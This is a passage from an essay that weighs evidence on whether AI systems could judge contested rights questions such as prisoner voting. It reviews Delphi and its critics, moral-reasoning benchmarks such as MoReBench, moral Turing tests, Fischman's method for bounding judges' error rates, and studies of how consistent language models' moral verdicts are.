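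Jiang and colleagues describe similar failures themselves. Delphi rated genocide as wrong but "okay" if it created jobs, apparently because creating jobs usually appears alongside good actions. It was also plainly inconsistent in rating drum practice as acceptable at 12:15 but rude at 12:30.

The institute added a disclaimer within days, and later made visitors tick three boxes before they could ask anything. Dazed's *An ethical AI trained on human morals has turned racist* reported that the software had been updated three times and now rejected genocide even "if it makes everybody happy". The article also quoted a critic, Mike Cook, who thought no such system could work.

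The researchers then trained a revised model, Delphi+. They selected 78,131 questions from the public, many about race, gender and other social identities, and had at least three crowdworkers check Delphi's answer to each. This was a sensible way to fix answers that almost everyone could see were wrong, but on a contested rights question it would add the opinions of three or more crowdworkers to the training data.

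### The human rights probe

To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues turned the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 38 sentence templates, such as "[group] have the right to equal pay". They filled each template with 213 descriptions of people, such as "women" or "homeless people", making 8,094 items. They assumed that everyone has every right in the Declaration, and counted it as an error whenever Delphi failed to affirm one.

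Delphi made errors on 1.3% of the items, or roughly 105 of them. The rates varied widely with the kind of group.

| Kind of group | Delphi errors (%) | Delphi+ errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-economic status | 6.07 | 2.02 |
| Continent of origin | 2.96 | 2.30 |
| Country of origin | 1.81 | 1.10 |
| Politics | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| Nationality | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Disability | 0.39 | 0.39 |
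| Religion | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Appearance | 0.20 | 0 |
| Personality, sexual orientation, gender | 0 | 0 |
| All items | 1.30 | 0.68 |

Poor and homeless people fared worst, along with people from places such as North Korea and the Middle East. Some of these errors may accurately describe the world. A reader could take a statement that "people from North Korea have the right to" something as a claim about North Korean law, and one template, "are held in slavery and servitude", reads most naturally as a claim of fact. When the researchers changed the wording to say that people *should* have each right, Delphi's error rate fell to 0.19%.

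The probe was good at detecting unequal treatment because it kept the right the same while changing the group. But it missed other kinds of bias. It found no errors for gender, even though visitors had gotten sexist answers from the website.

A perfect score on the probe would also have left the contested questions unanswered. The probe tested whether Delphi would affirm that people have a right, but most court disputes begin after both sides have agreed that the right exists. In *Sauvé*, for example, the parties disputed only whether the limit on prisoners' right to vote was justified.

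### From describing opinion to prescribing conduct

Talat, Blix and colleagues made the fullest case against Delphi in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), a revision of an earlier paper, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They object to the whole project more than to particular bad answers, and argue that any system of this kind is "unsafe at any accuracy". Some of the claims supporting that conclusion are stronger than others.

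One claim is that Delphi turns a description of average opinion into a prescription about what is right. A sociologist would report that most Americans disapprove of something, whereas Delphi simply answered "it's wrong", without mentioning Americans or how many agreed. Talat and colleagues say that moral judgments are by nature claims about how things ought to be, so a system that generates them sets norms whatever its developers intend.

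They contrast this with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was almost exactly right. Anyone could check the ox's weight, but there is no such check for morality, and the average view may be a prejudice. In parts of Europe, for example, most people hold hostile views of Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could reproduce that hostility.

Jiang and colleagues reply that the World Values Survey has reported people's moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them. Treating the majority's opinion as binding would need a further argument, which they don't offer. They add that a moral realist could see averaging people's opinions as a way to find the truth, much as averaging many guesses gives a good estimate of the number of marbles in a jar. They take no position on whether the realist is right.

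The reply about surveys is a good one. Naming the winner in an exit poll is different from voting for them, and Delphi's verdicts could be read the same way if they came with a label saying whose opinion they predicted. The 2025 version moves in this direction by describing Delphi as predicting "the moral judgements of US participants".

But the critics are right that when someone uses the predictions as a standard, the crowd's opinions start to shape decisions. Jiang and colleagues did this themselves when they used Delphi to steer a story-writing program towards the sentences Delphi rated most acceptable, so the crowd's opinions influenced what the program wrote. If an AI like Delphi could override a legislature, those opinions would influence the law. The marbles example doesn't justify this, because averaging removes errors only when they fall on both sides of the truth. Hostility to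 Roma pushes most of the answers the same way, and asking more people from the same population won't correct it.

### One verdict for a divided crowd

Talat and colleagues also object that Delphi's answers hide disagreement. If 55% of crowdworkers think a ban on prisoner voting is acceptable and 95% think the same of a ban on mowing the lawn at midnight, Delphi could answer "it's okay" to both, and a reader would not learn that people are almost evenly split on the first. They think this matters because societies revise their morality through argument, as they did over slavery, and dissenters cannot argue against a verdict given without reasons.

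Delphi's critics also argue that its developers cannot treat the diversity of their data as a strength, because although a description of opinion should include conflicting judgments, a moral system built from them would contradict itself.

Jiang and colleagues call this last step "philosophically mistaken", and they are right. Conflicting inputs don't have to produce a contradictory result. Moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and revise them until they fit together, a method Rawls called reflective equilibrium. However, the researchers concede that Delphi does not resolve conflicts this way, and they leave predicting a range of opinions to future work. Their reply therefore refutes the charge of contradiction but doesn't answer the complaint about hidden disagreement.

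The 2025 version cites Talat and colleagues once, as an example of critics who stress how individual and personal morality is. It replies that research in law, anthropology and psychology has found a good deal of moral agreement across societies. But Talat and colleagues made a different argument. They described ethics as a social and political process, and they could accept that nearly everyone condemns murder while still objecting to a single verdict where people are divided. The 2025 version does report some results separately for cases on which all five labellers agreed and cases on which they didn't, but it counts the majority's answer as correct even in the divided cases.

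### The standing to judge

The remaining claim is that Delphi has no standing to judge, however good its answers are. Talat and colleagues argue that taking part in moral debate requires agency, which language models lack, and that nobody can hold a model responsible for its outputs. A crowdworker can answer for her own judgment of a situation, but she has no control over what a model does with it and may never find out. No particular person is therefore accountable for Delphi's answers, even though they look like public opinion.

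Jiang and colleagues largely agree about how people should use Delphi. They wrote that it "should not be used as an independent moral authority", that humans should decide when to apply it, and that governments should regulate such systems. In 2025 they wrote that it "certainly is not ready" to guide people's everyday decisions, and left it to theorists and society to debate whether a successor might give moral advice.

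The phrase "not ready" suggests that a better system might qualify, whereas Talat and colleagues think improving the accuracy would not help. Their objection resembles Waldron's process-related reasons. It still stands after the researchers' replies, in which they don't contest it for the present system.

Even so, a parliament could pass a law giving an AI limited powers in decisions about rights, and answer to voters for it. People would then have someone to blame, but a prisoner who lost his case would still need a way to challenge the verdict itself.

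### Predicting opinion and judging correctly

Both sides can accept the 92.8% score. Talat and colleagues say that even a very good model of this kind could at best reproduce what a poll would find among the people who supplied the labels, at the time they supplied them. Jiang and colleagues say they aimed to describe moral opinion, and the score is good evidence that they succeeded. Discover misdescribed the test in its headline, *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, since the test was largely about everyday conduct.

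Some of that conduct barely involves morality. Delphi's verdicts covered wearing a bright orange shirt to a funeral and drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, and Talat and colleagues object that the second is a question about health. The 2025 version of the Delphi paper answers that psychologists have found no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. That may be true, but accuracy about what to wear to a funeral is still poor evidence that a model can judge questions about rights.

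Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, explain the gap between prediction and judgment with an analogy from mathematics. Many people believe that dividing a number always makes it smaller. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would repeat this mistake, and would lose marks if it gave the right answer. Any score against an imperfect answer key has the same flaw, including Delphi's.

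Jiang and colleagues accept that crowds can be wrong, and follow Rawls's later view that ethics has to "work from both ends", with general principles correcting popular judgments. In 2025 they tried this by combining Delphi with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", drawn from the philosopher Bernard Gert. The combined system did 3.7% better on difficult questions from the public and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank. But the labels for the difficult questions came from a majority vote of five crowdworkers, so the researchers were still relying on popular judgment to test how well their principles corrected it.

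A successor to Delphi trained on British opinion could predict the public's view of prisoner voting almost perfectly. MPs could use it like a poll to learn whether most voters supported the ban. If the public and Parliament disagreed, the prediction would be equally accurate whichever of them was right.

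## Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict

A tester can assess a judge's reasons for a verdict on prisoner voting even when nobody can say which verdict is correct. A judge who gets the number of prisoners wrong or contradicts herself has reasoned badly, whichever side she takes. Several groups, including Snoswell and colleagues, therefore want to score AI models on whether they identify the relevant considerations, weigh them and reach a conclusion that follows. The tester then doesn't need an answer key for verdicts, but somebody has to write down what good reasoning contains.

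### Performance and competence

In 2026, Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing the moral competence of AI models. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of May's university, a model shows moral performance if it gives morally appropriate answers, and moral competence if it gives them on the basis of the considerations that matter morally. May doesn't think current systems are competent in this sense, but says future ones might be.

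The roadmap calls for questions that cannot have appeared in a model's training data. Testers should ask each question in several forms, because models have given opposite answers to multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. They should also vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but a competent model should change its judgment if the lie protects a surprise party, and not if the lie is told on a Tuesday instead of a Monday.

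In a test of this kind, Kilov and colleagues asked six models and some lay people to analyse 12 published scenarios, then had 590 raters compare the answers in pairs. No model did worse than the lay people. The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios without morally loaded words and with the relevant facts scattered among irrelevant ones. This time, raters judged three of the six models worse than lay people at picking out what mattered. The researchers estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win about 53% of such comparisons with lay people on the published scenarios and 41% on the new ones. The comparison favoured people somewhat, because the researchers used the best of several human answers but the first answer from each model.

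People may also disagree about which details are relevant to a contested rights question. The majority in *Hirst* thought the length of a prisoner's sentence and the gravity of the offence mattered. Someone who believes citizens should keep the vote whatever they have done would say that changing a sentence from two years to ten should make no difference, and would therefore mark the same model differently from the majority. May and his colleagues recognise that morality varies between cultures and suggest separate tests for each, but people within one country disagree about prisoner voting.

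### How MoReBench scores an answer

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the most ambitious test of moral reasoning so far, has 1,000 scenarios. In about 59% of them, someone wants advice, such as a person whose friend has cooked them an unappealing meal to show they care. In the rest, the AI has to act, for example as a research agent that could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

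The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy. About 64% had doctorates, and more than half came from the United States. For each scenario, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning and weighted each one from +3 for "critically important" to −3 for "critically detrimental". A second expert reviewed the list and could change it. The finished benchmark has 23,018 criteria.

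Chiu and colleagues mainly graded each model's thinking trace, the reasoning it writes before its final answer. Some companies release only a summary of this trace. Another AI model, GPT-oss-120b, judged whether the trace met each criterion. A trace scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative ones, and 0 if it does the opposite.

The researchers compared the automated grader's decisions with those of human experts, on a measure where 100 is a perfect match. The grader scored 76 in its worst category. GPT-5 scored 77 but cost about 80 times as much. Random mistakes by the grader would largely cancel out over thousands of criteria, but a bias towards a certain style of writing would distort the results however many criteria there were.

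### What the models scored

The table shows the share of criteria that 14 models satisfied.

| What the criteria cover | Average (%) | Lowest and highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7 | 32.1 to 69.1 |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6 | 32.1 to 71.0 |
| Reasoning logically, by weighing considerations against each other | 47.9 | 26.9 to 65.1 |
| Giving helpful guidance | 50.1 | 27.0 to 71.1 |
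| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1 | 72.0 to 85.5 |

The paper's text gives 41.5% for logical reasoning and 77.5% for avoiding harm, but these figures don't match the individual results in its table. Scale AI, which helped build the benchmark, gives 47.9% and 81.1%. By either set of figures, the models satisfied fewer than half of the criteria for logical reasoning.

In one scenario, students rely so heavily on an AI chess tutor that they have stopped thinking for themselves, but cutting back its help might hurt them in a coming tournament. GPT-5-mini stated the trade-off and proposed a way to manage it. Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that the tutor could hinder learning but left this out of its recommendation.

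MoReBench scores barely correlated with scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning, or with users' preferences (the correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216). Chiu and colleagues conclude that those abilities don't predict moral reasoning. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 14 models, because with so few, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. Still, the results don't support the argument that an AI must be good at judging rights because it is good at mathematics.

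Length also affected the scores. In all five model families, a smaller model scored higher than the largest one, perhaps because smaller models write out more of their steps, which gives the grader more to credit. After the researchers adjusted for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families.

### Whether the criteria were too demanding

In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar used the same data to argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that models reason much better than these scores suggest. Lazar had also worked on the more sceptical papers by Kilov and Snoswell.

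Zhu and Lazar first had models write the criteria, as the experts had done. On a sample of 100 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89.0% of what the experts had included, GPT-5.4's covered 88.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6%. When the same models wrote ordinary answers, they scored between 68% and 72%. The models can apparently list many considerations that they leave out of their answers, though leaving out a minor one isn't necessarily a fault.

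The results for small models make this finding harder to interpret. Mistral 7B covered 85.7% of the experts' content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers scored only 54.1%. Either small models already contain most of the relevant moral knowledge, or writing a list is too easy a test. A list can also include every consideration without weighing any of them, and a judge deciding a contested rights question mostly has to weigh them. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing criteria and constructing an argument are different tasks.

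Zhu and Lazar also found that points appearing only in the models' lists outnumbered those appearing only in the experts' lists by more than two to one. About four-fifths of the models' extra points concerned how to reason or admit uncertainty, such as separating facts from assumptions. They acknowledge that some philosophers wouldn't count such points as moral considerations.

Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the experts' criteria broke MoReBench's own rules. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include, without depending on one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the criteria that failed this standard and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. This altered 5,043 of the 11,450 criteria, or 44%. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained between 17 and 21 points.

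The complaint is reasonable, because some of the original criteria required several things at once. But a more general criterion is usually easier to meet, and the two models that revised the marking scheme were also among those whose scores went up. Whether 71 or 89 is the fairer mark depends on how much a good moral argument must contain, and the two teams disagree about that.

Zhu and Lazar point out that nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a human's unless people do the same task. MoReBench includes a small comparison of this kind. Experts wrote what they considered high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 scenarios, and averaged 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1. The word limit may have lowered their scores, but even philosophers' best efforts fell well short of other philosophers' criteria. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons worse than people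 do.

### Asking people whose reasoning is better

A simpler method is to show people two pieces of moral reasoning and ask which they prefer. Danica Dillion and colleagues did this in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), using advice from GPT-4o and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, with no significant difference in nuance.

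The study measured perceived expertise. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that someone reading quickly might reject an answer Appiah had thought about long and earnestly. He saw no reason to trust the average crowdworker's judgment over Appiah's.

Asking specialists would partly meet that objection. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), 11 academics and members of the clergy compared Appiah's advice with GPT-4's without knowing which was which, and chose GPT-4's 55.5% of the time. Because the panel was so small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 34% to 75%, so the experiment can't show which adviser specialists prefer.

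Kilov and colleagues found that raters scored professional philosophers no higher than lay people on any part of the task. This may be because philosophers have no advantage with everyday dilemmas. But the raters were also lay people, and they may have missed an advantage if Cholbi is right that non-experts can't recognise moral expertise.

### The moral Turing test

In a standard Turing test, a computer passes if judges cannot tell its answers from a person's. Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a version for moral discussion. They also suggested a comparative form in which judges say whose answers are more moral, since a computer might fail the first version by giving better answers than a person would.

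Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran both the comparative and the standard test in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about acts such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and an undergraduate the other. Before learning that a computer was involved, participants rated GPT-4's passages as more virtuous, fair and trustworthy, though no more compassionate, so GPT-4 passed the comparative test. It failed the standard test because 80% of participants identified the computer's passage more than half the time once they knew to look for it.

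The undergraduates' passages were the best of 68 students' work, but GPT-4's were slightly longer and differently worded. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to style. The test is also weak evidence about contested questions, since almost everyone agrees that armed robbery is wrong.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, asked 230 people to guess whether a person or a GPT-3.5 model had written each answer, and to say whether they agreed with it. In dilemmas about personally harming someone, such as pushing one person off a bridge to save five, participants agreed more with the AI's answers than with the human answers. Yet in every kind of scenario, they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written. Because participants were guessing, believing that a machine wrote an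 answer may have made them disagree with it, or disliking an answer may have made them think a machine wrote it.

Meincke and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by randomly choosing which participants would see the source. People chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 53.7% of the time when they didn't know who had written it and 46.8% of the time when they did, even though the advice was identical. Whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who wrote it, so approval must also measure something else. If a country chose its moral judge by public approval, the result could depend on whether voters knew which candidate was the AI.

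### Two good essays on prisoner voting

Suppose an expert writes these criteria for an essay on whether a state may bar all prisoners from voting.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains whom the ban affects and for how long | +3 |
| Identifies the purpose of the ban and asks whether it works | +3 |
| Considers a narrower rule, such as a cut-off by length of sentence | +2 |
| Explains how the loss of the vote compares in importance with that purpose | +3 |
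| Claims that prisoners have no rights | −3 |

One writer opposes the ban, arguing that people subject to the law keep an equal claim to help make it, and that nothing the ban achieves is important enough to override this claim. Another supports it, arguing that people who commit serious crimes break the terms on which citizens share power, and that a prison sentence is a fair sign of a serious crime. Each considers the opposing case and a narrower rule before reaching a conclusion, and both essays earn all 14 points.

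If the question has a single correct answer, one of these essays is wrong. Good reasoning reliably leads to a true conclusion only when its premises are true, and the writers start from different premises about what gives a person a claim to vote. Improving either writer's reasoning wouldn't settle that disagreement.

Chiu and colleagues designed MoReBench for cases with more than one defensible conclusion, and they checked whether its grading criteria favoured one side. For each of 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote an essay defending a randomly chosen conclusion, and another group wrote one defending the opposite conclusion. The first group averaged 0.53 and the second 0.55, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, this check could easily miss a bias. Because the researchers assigned sides at random, each group would have defended the favoured conclusion about half the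 time, so their averages would have been similar even if the criteria for every dilemma strongly favoured one answer. A better check would measure the gap between the two essays' scores on each dilemma.

Criteria that passed this stricter check would be fair to both sides, but they would not show which side was right. An AI that scored 90 while MPs' speeches scored 60 would have argued better than the MPs. It would be more accurate only if the MPs' poor arguments had also led them to wrong verdicts, and people often defend correct conclusions badly.

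### Expert criteria and the return of the circle

If the expert adds a sixth criterion, "Recognises that prisoners keep an equal claim to a say in making the law", with a weight of +3, the essay against the ban scores 17 out of 17 and the essay for it scores 14 out of 17, or 82%. The second writer appears to reason less well but has only rejected a premise the expert accepts. The tester is again measuring agreement with the scorer, which is the circularity that McGrath's argument predicts.

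Weights can have the same effect less visibly. An expert who gives +3 for discussing equal citizenship and +1 for discussing what offenders owe their victims will tend to reward opponents of the ban. MoReBench's criteria against illegal advice create a different problem. They are sensible for a chatbot that advises the public, but a judge deciding whether to override a statute can't treat the statute as settling the matter.

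Choosing the experts is also difficult. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgments about cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it approximated the advice of whoever had trained it. Medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and ethical frameworks. MoReBench draws on 53 experts, but the criteria for any one scenario come mainly from two people, a writer and a reviewer.

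Chiu and colleagues also wrote 150 examples that test whether a model can reason within a specified moral theory. Models satisfied 65.9% of the criteria on average when following Kant and 64.8% when following Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, but only 56.7% when following David Gauthier, who bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would make. A tester can score this kind of reasoning without choosing a theory, but a legislature would have to choose one before using the reasoning to decide whether prisoners may vote.

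### Agreeing about faults

Supporters of this approach can reply that people agree about bad reasoning more readily than about conclusions. Both sides of the prisoner-voting dispute can object to a speech that misstates the law or contradicts itself. They can agree that a defence of the ban must explain its exception for people jailed over unpaid fines. A tester could show draft criteria to critics from each side and keep only the criteria that both sides accept. The scores would then nearly meet Waldron's demand for reasons that people can accept without giving up their side.

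When two experts independently applied MoReBench's criteria to the same answers, their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But applying criteria that someone else has chosen is easier than agreeing on what the criteria should be. Kilov and colleagues gave their raters only general questions, such as which answer weighed the considerations better. In their second experiment, an average of 73% of raters sided with the majority. With eight or nine raters for each comparison, random choices would have produced about 64%. The raters' agreement was therefore modest, although many of the answers may have been almost equally good.

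Using only criteria that both sides accept has the drawback of excluding those that would separate them. The remaining criteria would identify careless judges, whether human or AI, but careful supporters and careful opponents of the ban would both score well. These criteria could help the AI's case when a law depends on an obvious fault in the legislature's reasoning. The majority in *Hirst* thought they had found such a fault because they saw no evidence that Parliament had ever substantively debated whether the ban was still justified. In 2011, MPs held that debate and voted to support the ban.

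## What disagreement among judges reveals without an answer key

When judges give opposite answers to a question that has one right answer, some of them must be wrong. We can tell, without an answer key or an opinion about prisoners, that at least five of the seventeen judges in *Hirst* were mistaken, and that twelve were if the majority was wrong. In *Sauvé*, either four or five of the nine judges were mistaken, so as a group they did about as well on that question as they would have by guessing.

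The same reasoning can set a minimum on a whole court's errors and detect when an AI contradicts itself. With stronger assumptions, statisticians can estimate accuracy from patterns of agreement, but those assumptions are hard to defend for contested rights questions.

### The smallest error rate that fits a court's record

In most trial courts, a single judge decides each case, so nobody finds out how a colleague would have decided it. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, showed that if such a court assigns cases at random, researchers can still calculate a minimum error rate from its records.

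Random assignment gives every judge roughly the same mix of cases. If one judge grants 20% of claims and another grants 60%, they would disagree about at least 40% of the cases if they both heard all of them. If every case has one right answer, one of the two would be wrong each time they disagreed. Their error rates would therefore add up to at least 40%, an average of at least 20% each.

For a larger court, suppose the claimant should win in a share *q* of cases, and a particular judge rules for the claimant in a share *p*. The judge's error rate is at least the distance between *p* and *q*, because a judge who grants too few claims must have wrongly rejected at least *q* − *p* of the cases, and one who grants too many must have wrongly granted at least *p* − *q*. Nobody knows *q*, but if the judges have equal caseloads, their average distance from *q* is smallest when *q* equals the median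 judge's rate. The court's error rate is therefore at least the judges' average distance from the median, whatever the right answers are.

In a conference draft of the article, Fischman imagines seven judges who rule for the claimant in 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of cases. The median is 30%, and the judges' rates differ from it by 20, 10, 5, 0, 5, 20 and 30 points. These differences add up to 90, and dividing by seven gives a minimum average error of 12.9%.

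That figure assumes every case has one right answer. If we assume instead that judges never make mistakes, then every case on which the strictest and most lenient judges would differ has no single right answer. Their rates are 50 points apart, so this would be true of at least half of the cases.

If only a share *u* of the cases is indeterminate, a judge can rule for the claimant at any rate from *q* to *q* + *u* without necessarily making a mistake. If a judge's rate falls outside that range, their error rate is at least the distance to the nearer end. The minimum error rates for the seven judges are as follows.

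| Share of cases with no single right answer | Lowest possible average error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0% |

The table provides the kind of evidence Waldron asks for. A follower of Dworkin will think the first row is about right, and a follower of Hart will probably prefer one further down. Both can accept the whole table because the calculation doesn't depend on which cases the claimants should have won.

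Disagreement among judges is weak evidence of how often they err. The error rate is as low as 12.9% only if the median judge is always right and the other judges agree with her about which claims are strongest. Fischman also derives a maximum, which for this court is 87.1% if every case has one right answer. The rate would be that high only if most of the judges would decide every case wrongly. He finds this implausible for most courts, but thinks it could happen where the law is out of date or the legal system is unjust.

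A tester learns more when judges decide the same cases. In the United States Supreme Court's terms from 2000 to 2009, Justice Clarence Thomas cast 29% of his votes in the liberal direction and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg cast 62%. Those two figures alone would allow them to have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. Because they sat on the same court, Fischman could count their disagreements and found that they disagreed in 41% of cases. If each case had one right answer, the two justices were wrong at least 20.5% of the time on average, but the count doesn't show which of them was wrong more often.

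### Asylum claims in New York

In the draft, Fischman applies the method to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in the New York Immigration Court in 2003. Fischman chose one nationality and one type of claim so that the judges' caseloads would be comparable, and left out claims raised to resist deportation because the court may not have assigned them to judges at random.

Among the judges who decided at least 50 of these cases, one granted 2% of claims and another granted 89%, with the others spread fairly evenly between them. Fischman estimates that two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed about at least a quarter of the cases. If every claim had one right answer, the judges decided at least 20% of them wrongly, or more than 500 claims. If a fifth of the claims were indeterminate, the minimum error falls to 10%. The judges could all have been faultless only if at least 84% of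 the claims were indeterminate. (That is slightly less than the 87-point range in grant rates, presumably because of his adjustments for chance. He noted in the draft that this part of the method still needed correcting, but expected the results to change little.)

Differences this large have persisted. TRAC, a research organisation that compiles American immigration court records, reports that the range of denial rates among New York judges in fiscal years 2019 to 2024 was similar to the range in 2007.

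Asylum judges decide whether applicants are telling the truth as well as what the law requires, so some of these errors may have been factual. Still, only someone very sceptical of asylum law would hold that five claims in six had no right answer. The New York figures are therefore good evidence that human judges make many mistakes, but not that an AI would make fewer, because an AI that granted the same share of claims as the median judge could still grant the wrong ones.

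### A judge with nobody to disagree with

The government could eliminate these disparities by giving every claim to one AI. The minimum error rate would then fall from 20% to zero, even if the actual error rate rose, because Fischman's method detects error only through differences between judges.

Fischman describes a court with two judges who always agree and are always wrong. If the court then appoints a third judge who is always right, two judges picked at random will disagree two-thirds of the time. Anyone who judged the court by its consistency would conclude that the appointment had made it much worse, although it reduced the error rate from 100% to 67%.

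Consistency is valuable even when it doesn't improve accuracy. People can plan their lives around predictable rulings, and many would think it unfair for an applicant's future to depend on which judge heard the case. Justice Louis Brandeis thought that settling a legal rule was sometimes more important than settling it correctly. These are reasons to prefer a single AI to judges assigned by chance, but they don't favor it over a legislature, which also avoids this inconsistency by enacting one rule for everybody.

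### Making one judge disagree with itself

A consistency test applies Fischman's argument to a single AI by comparing its answers to two versions of a question, which differ only in irrelevant details, instead of comparing two judges. If each question has one right answer and the model reverses itself on 20% of the questions, at least 10% of its answers across both versions must be wrong.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran tests like this on 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. Small changes in wording reversed 7.5% of the models' verdicts, hardly more than chance, since verdicts varied 4% to 13% of the time when nothing had changed. Retelling the story from another point of view reversed 24.3% of verdicts. If the point of view really was irrelevant, at least 12% of the verdicts in that comparison were wrong.

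A point of view can carry information, because people who describe their own behaviour choose what to mention, and a sensible reader allows for that. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat the narrator's perspective as a clue to the social situation. They also found that verdicts were least stable in morally ambiguous cases, so verdicts on contested rights questions may be unstable too.

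#### Picnics and bad smells

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) chose details that are much harder to defend as relevant. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, split evenly among pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one might describe a foul smell. They placed each story before moral questions from three existing collections and measured how much it changed the probability that a model would give each answer.

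In scenarios with no clearly right choice, the stories moved the probabilities by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. Even where one choice was clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 points less likely to choose it. In everyday situations from the collection used to train Delphi, they made Gemma 3 4B 48 points more likely to answer that someone's conduct was wrong.

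The emotional tone of the stories explains only part of this. Unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the clearly better choice by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did, so most of Llama's 30-point fall must have come from adding a story of any kind. But tone mattered a great deal for Gemma's verdicts on everyday conduct.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made the effect larger in some of them. Letting Qwen3 4B reason before answering also made little difference. In one case, the model treated an earlier bad experience with a roommate as a clue to what the person would probably do next. The question was which action to choose, and that clue would be relevant only to predicting behaviour.

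Three of the four main models were small, and the effects were weaker for the fourth, GPT-4.1. A shift in probability also needn't change the verdict, since a model that goes from 95% to 75% in favour of an answer will still usually give it. The results therefore can't show how often reading about a picnic would change a leading late-2026 model's verdict on a law, but they do show that a tester would need to check.

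#### Consistency without better judgment

Even if inconsistency reveals error, training a model to be more consistent can fail to improve its judgment, as De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) show in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. The three Google DeepMind researchers originally set out to reward a model for good moral arguments, hoping it would also learn to judge well.

Researchers took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties. A small model, Gemma 4 4B, wrote arguments about each dilemma in batches of eight, from the standpoint of an assigned theory such as Kantian ethics or utilitarianism. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the kinds of argument that won.

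| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options change places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model reversed itself less than half as often when the options changed places. Its answers also became more decisive, with more uses of "must" and "should". But it was no less likely to side with the narrator, and it scored three points lower on the fables, the only one of these tests with an undisputed answer key. These results give no sign that the model's ethics improved, and the lower fable score is only weak evidence that they got worse, because matching a fable to its moral is partly a test of reading.

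The second row is also a consistency test. The researchers counted the model as siding with the narrator when it did so from both people's perspectives, which is a contradiction unless neither was at fault. Training reduced one kind of inconsistency but barely changed another.

#### Philosophers and parliaments

Humans fail these tests too. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers versions of the trolley problem, in which a person can save several people by sacrificing one. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' verdicts at least as much as it affected those of other academics. In a later experiment, the effect was just as large among those who said they were experts on the problem, and among those the researchers told to stop and think about other ways of describing it.

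The experiments varied the order in which groups of people read the cases, which is a different test from swapping two options. Because they compared groups, they can't show which individuals would have changed their minds, but they can still reveal error. If 70% of one group approved of an act and only 50% of the other did, Fischman's reasoning would put the average error at 10% or more.

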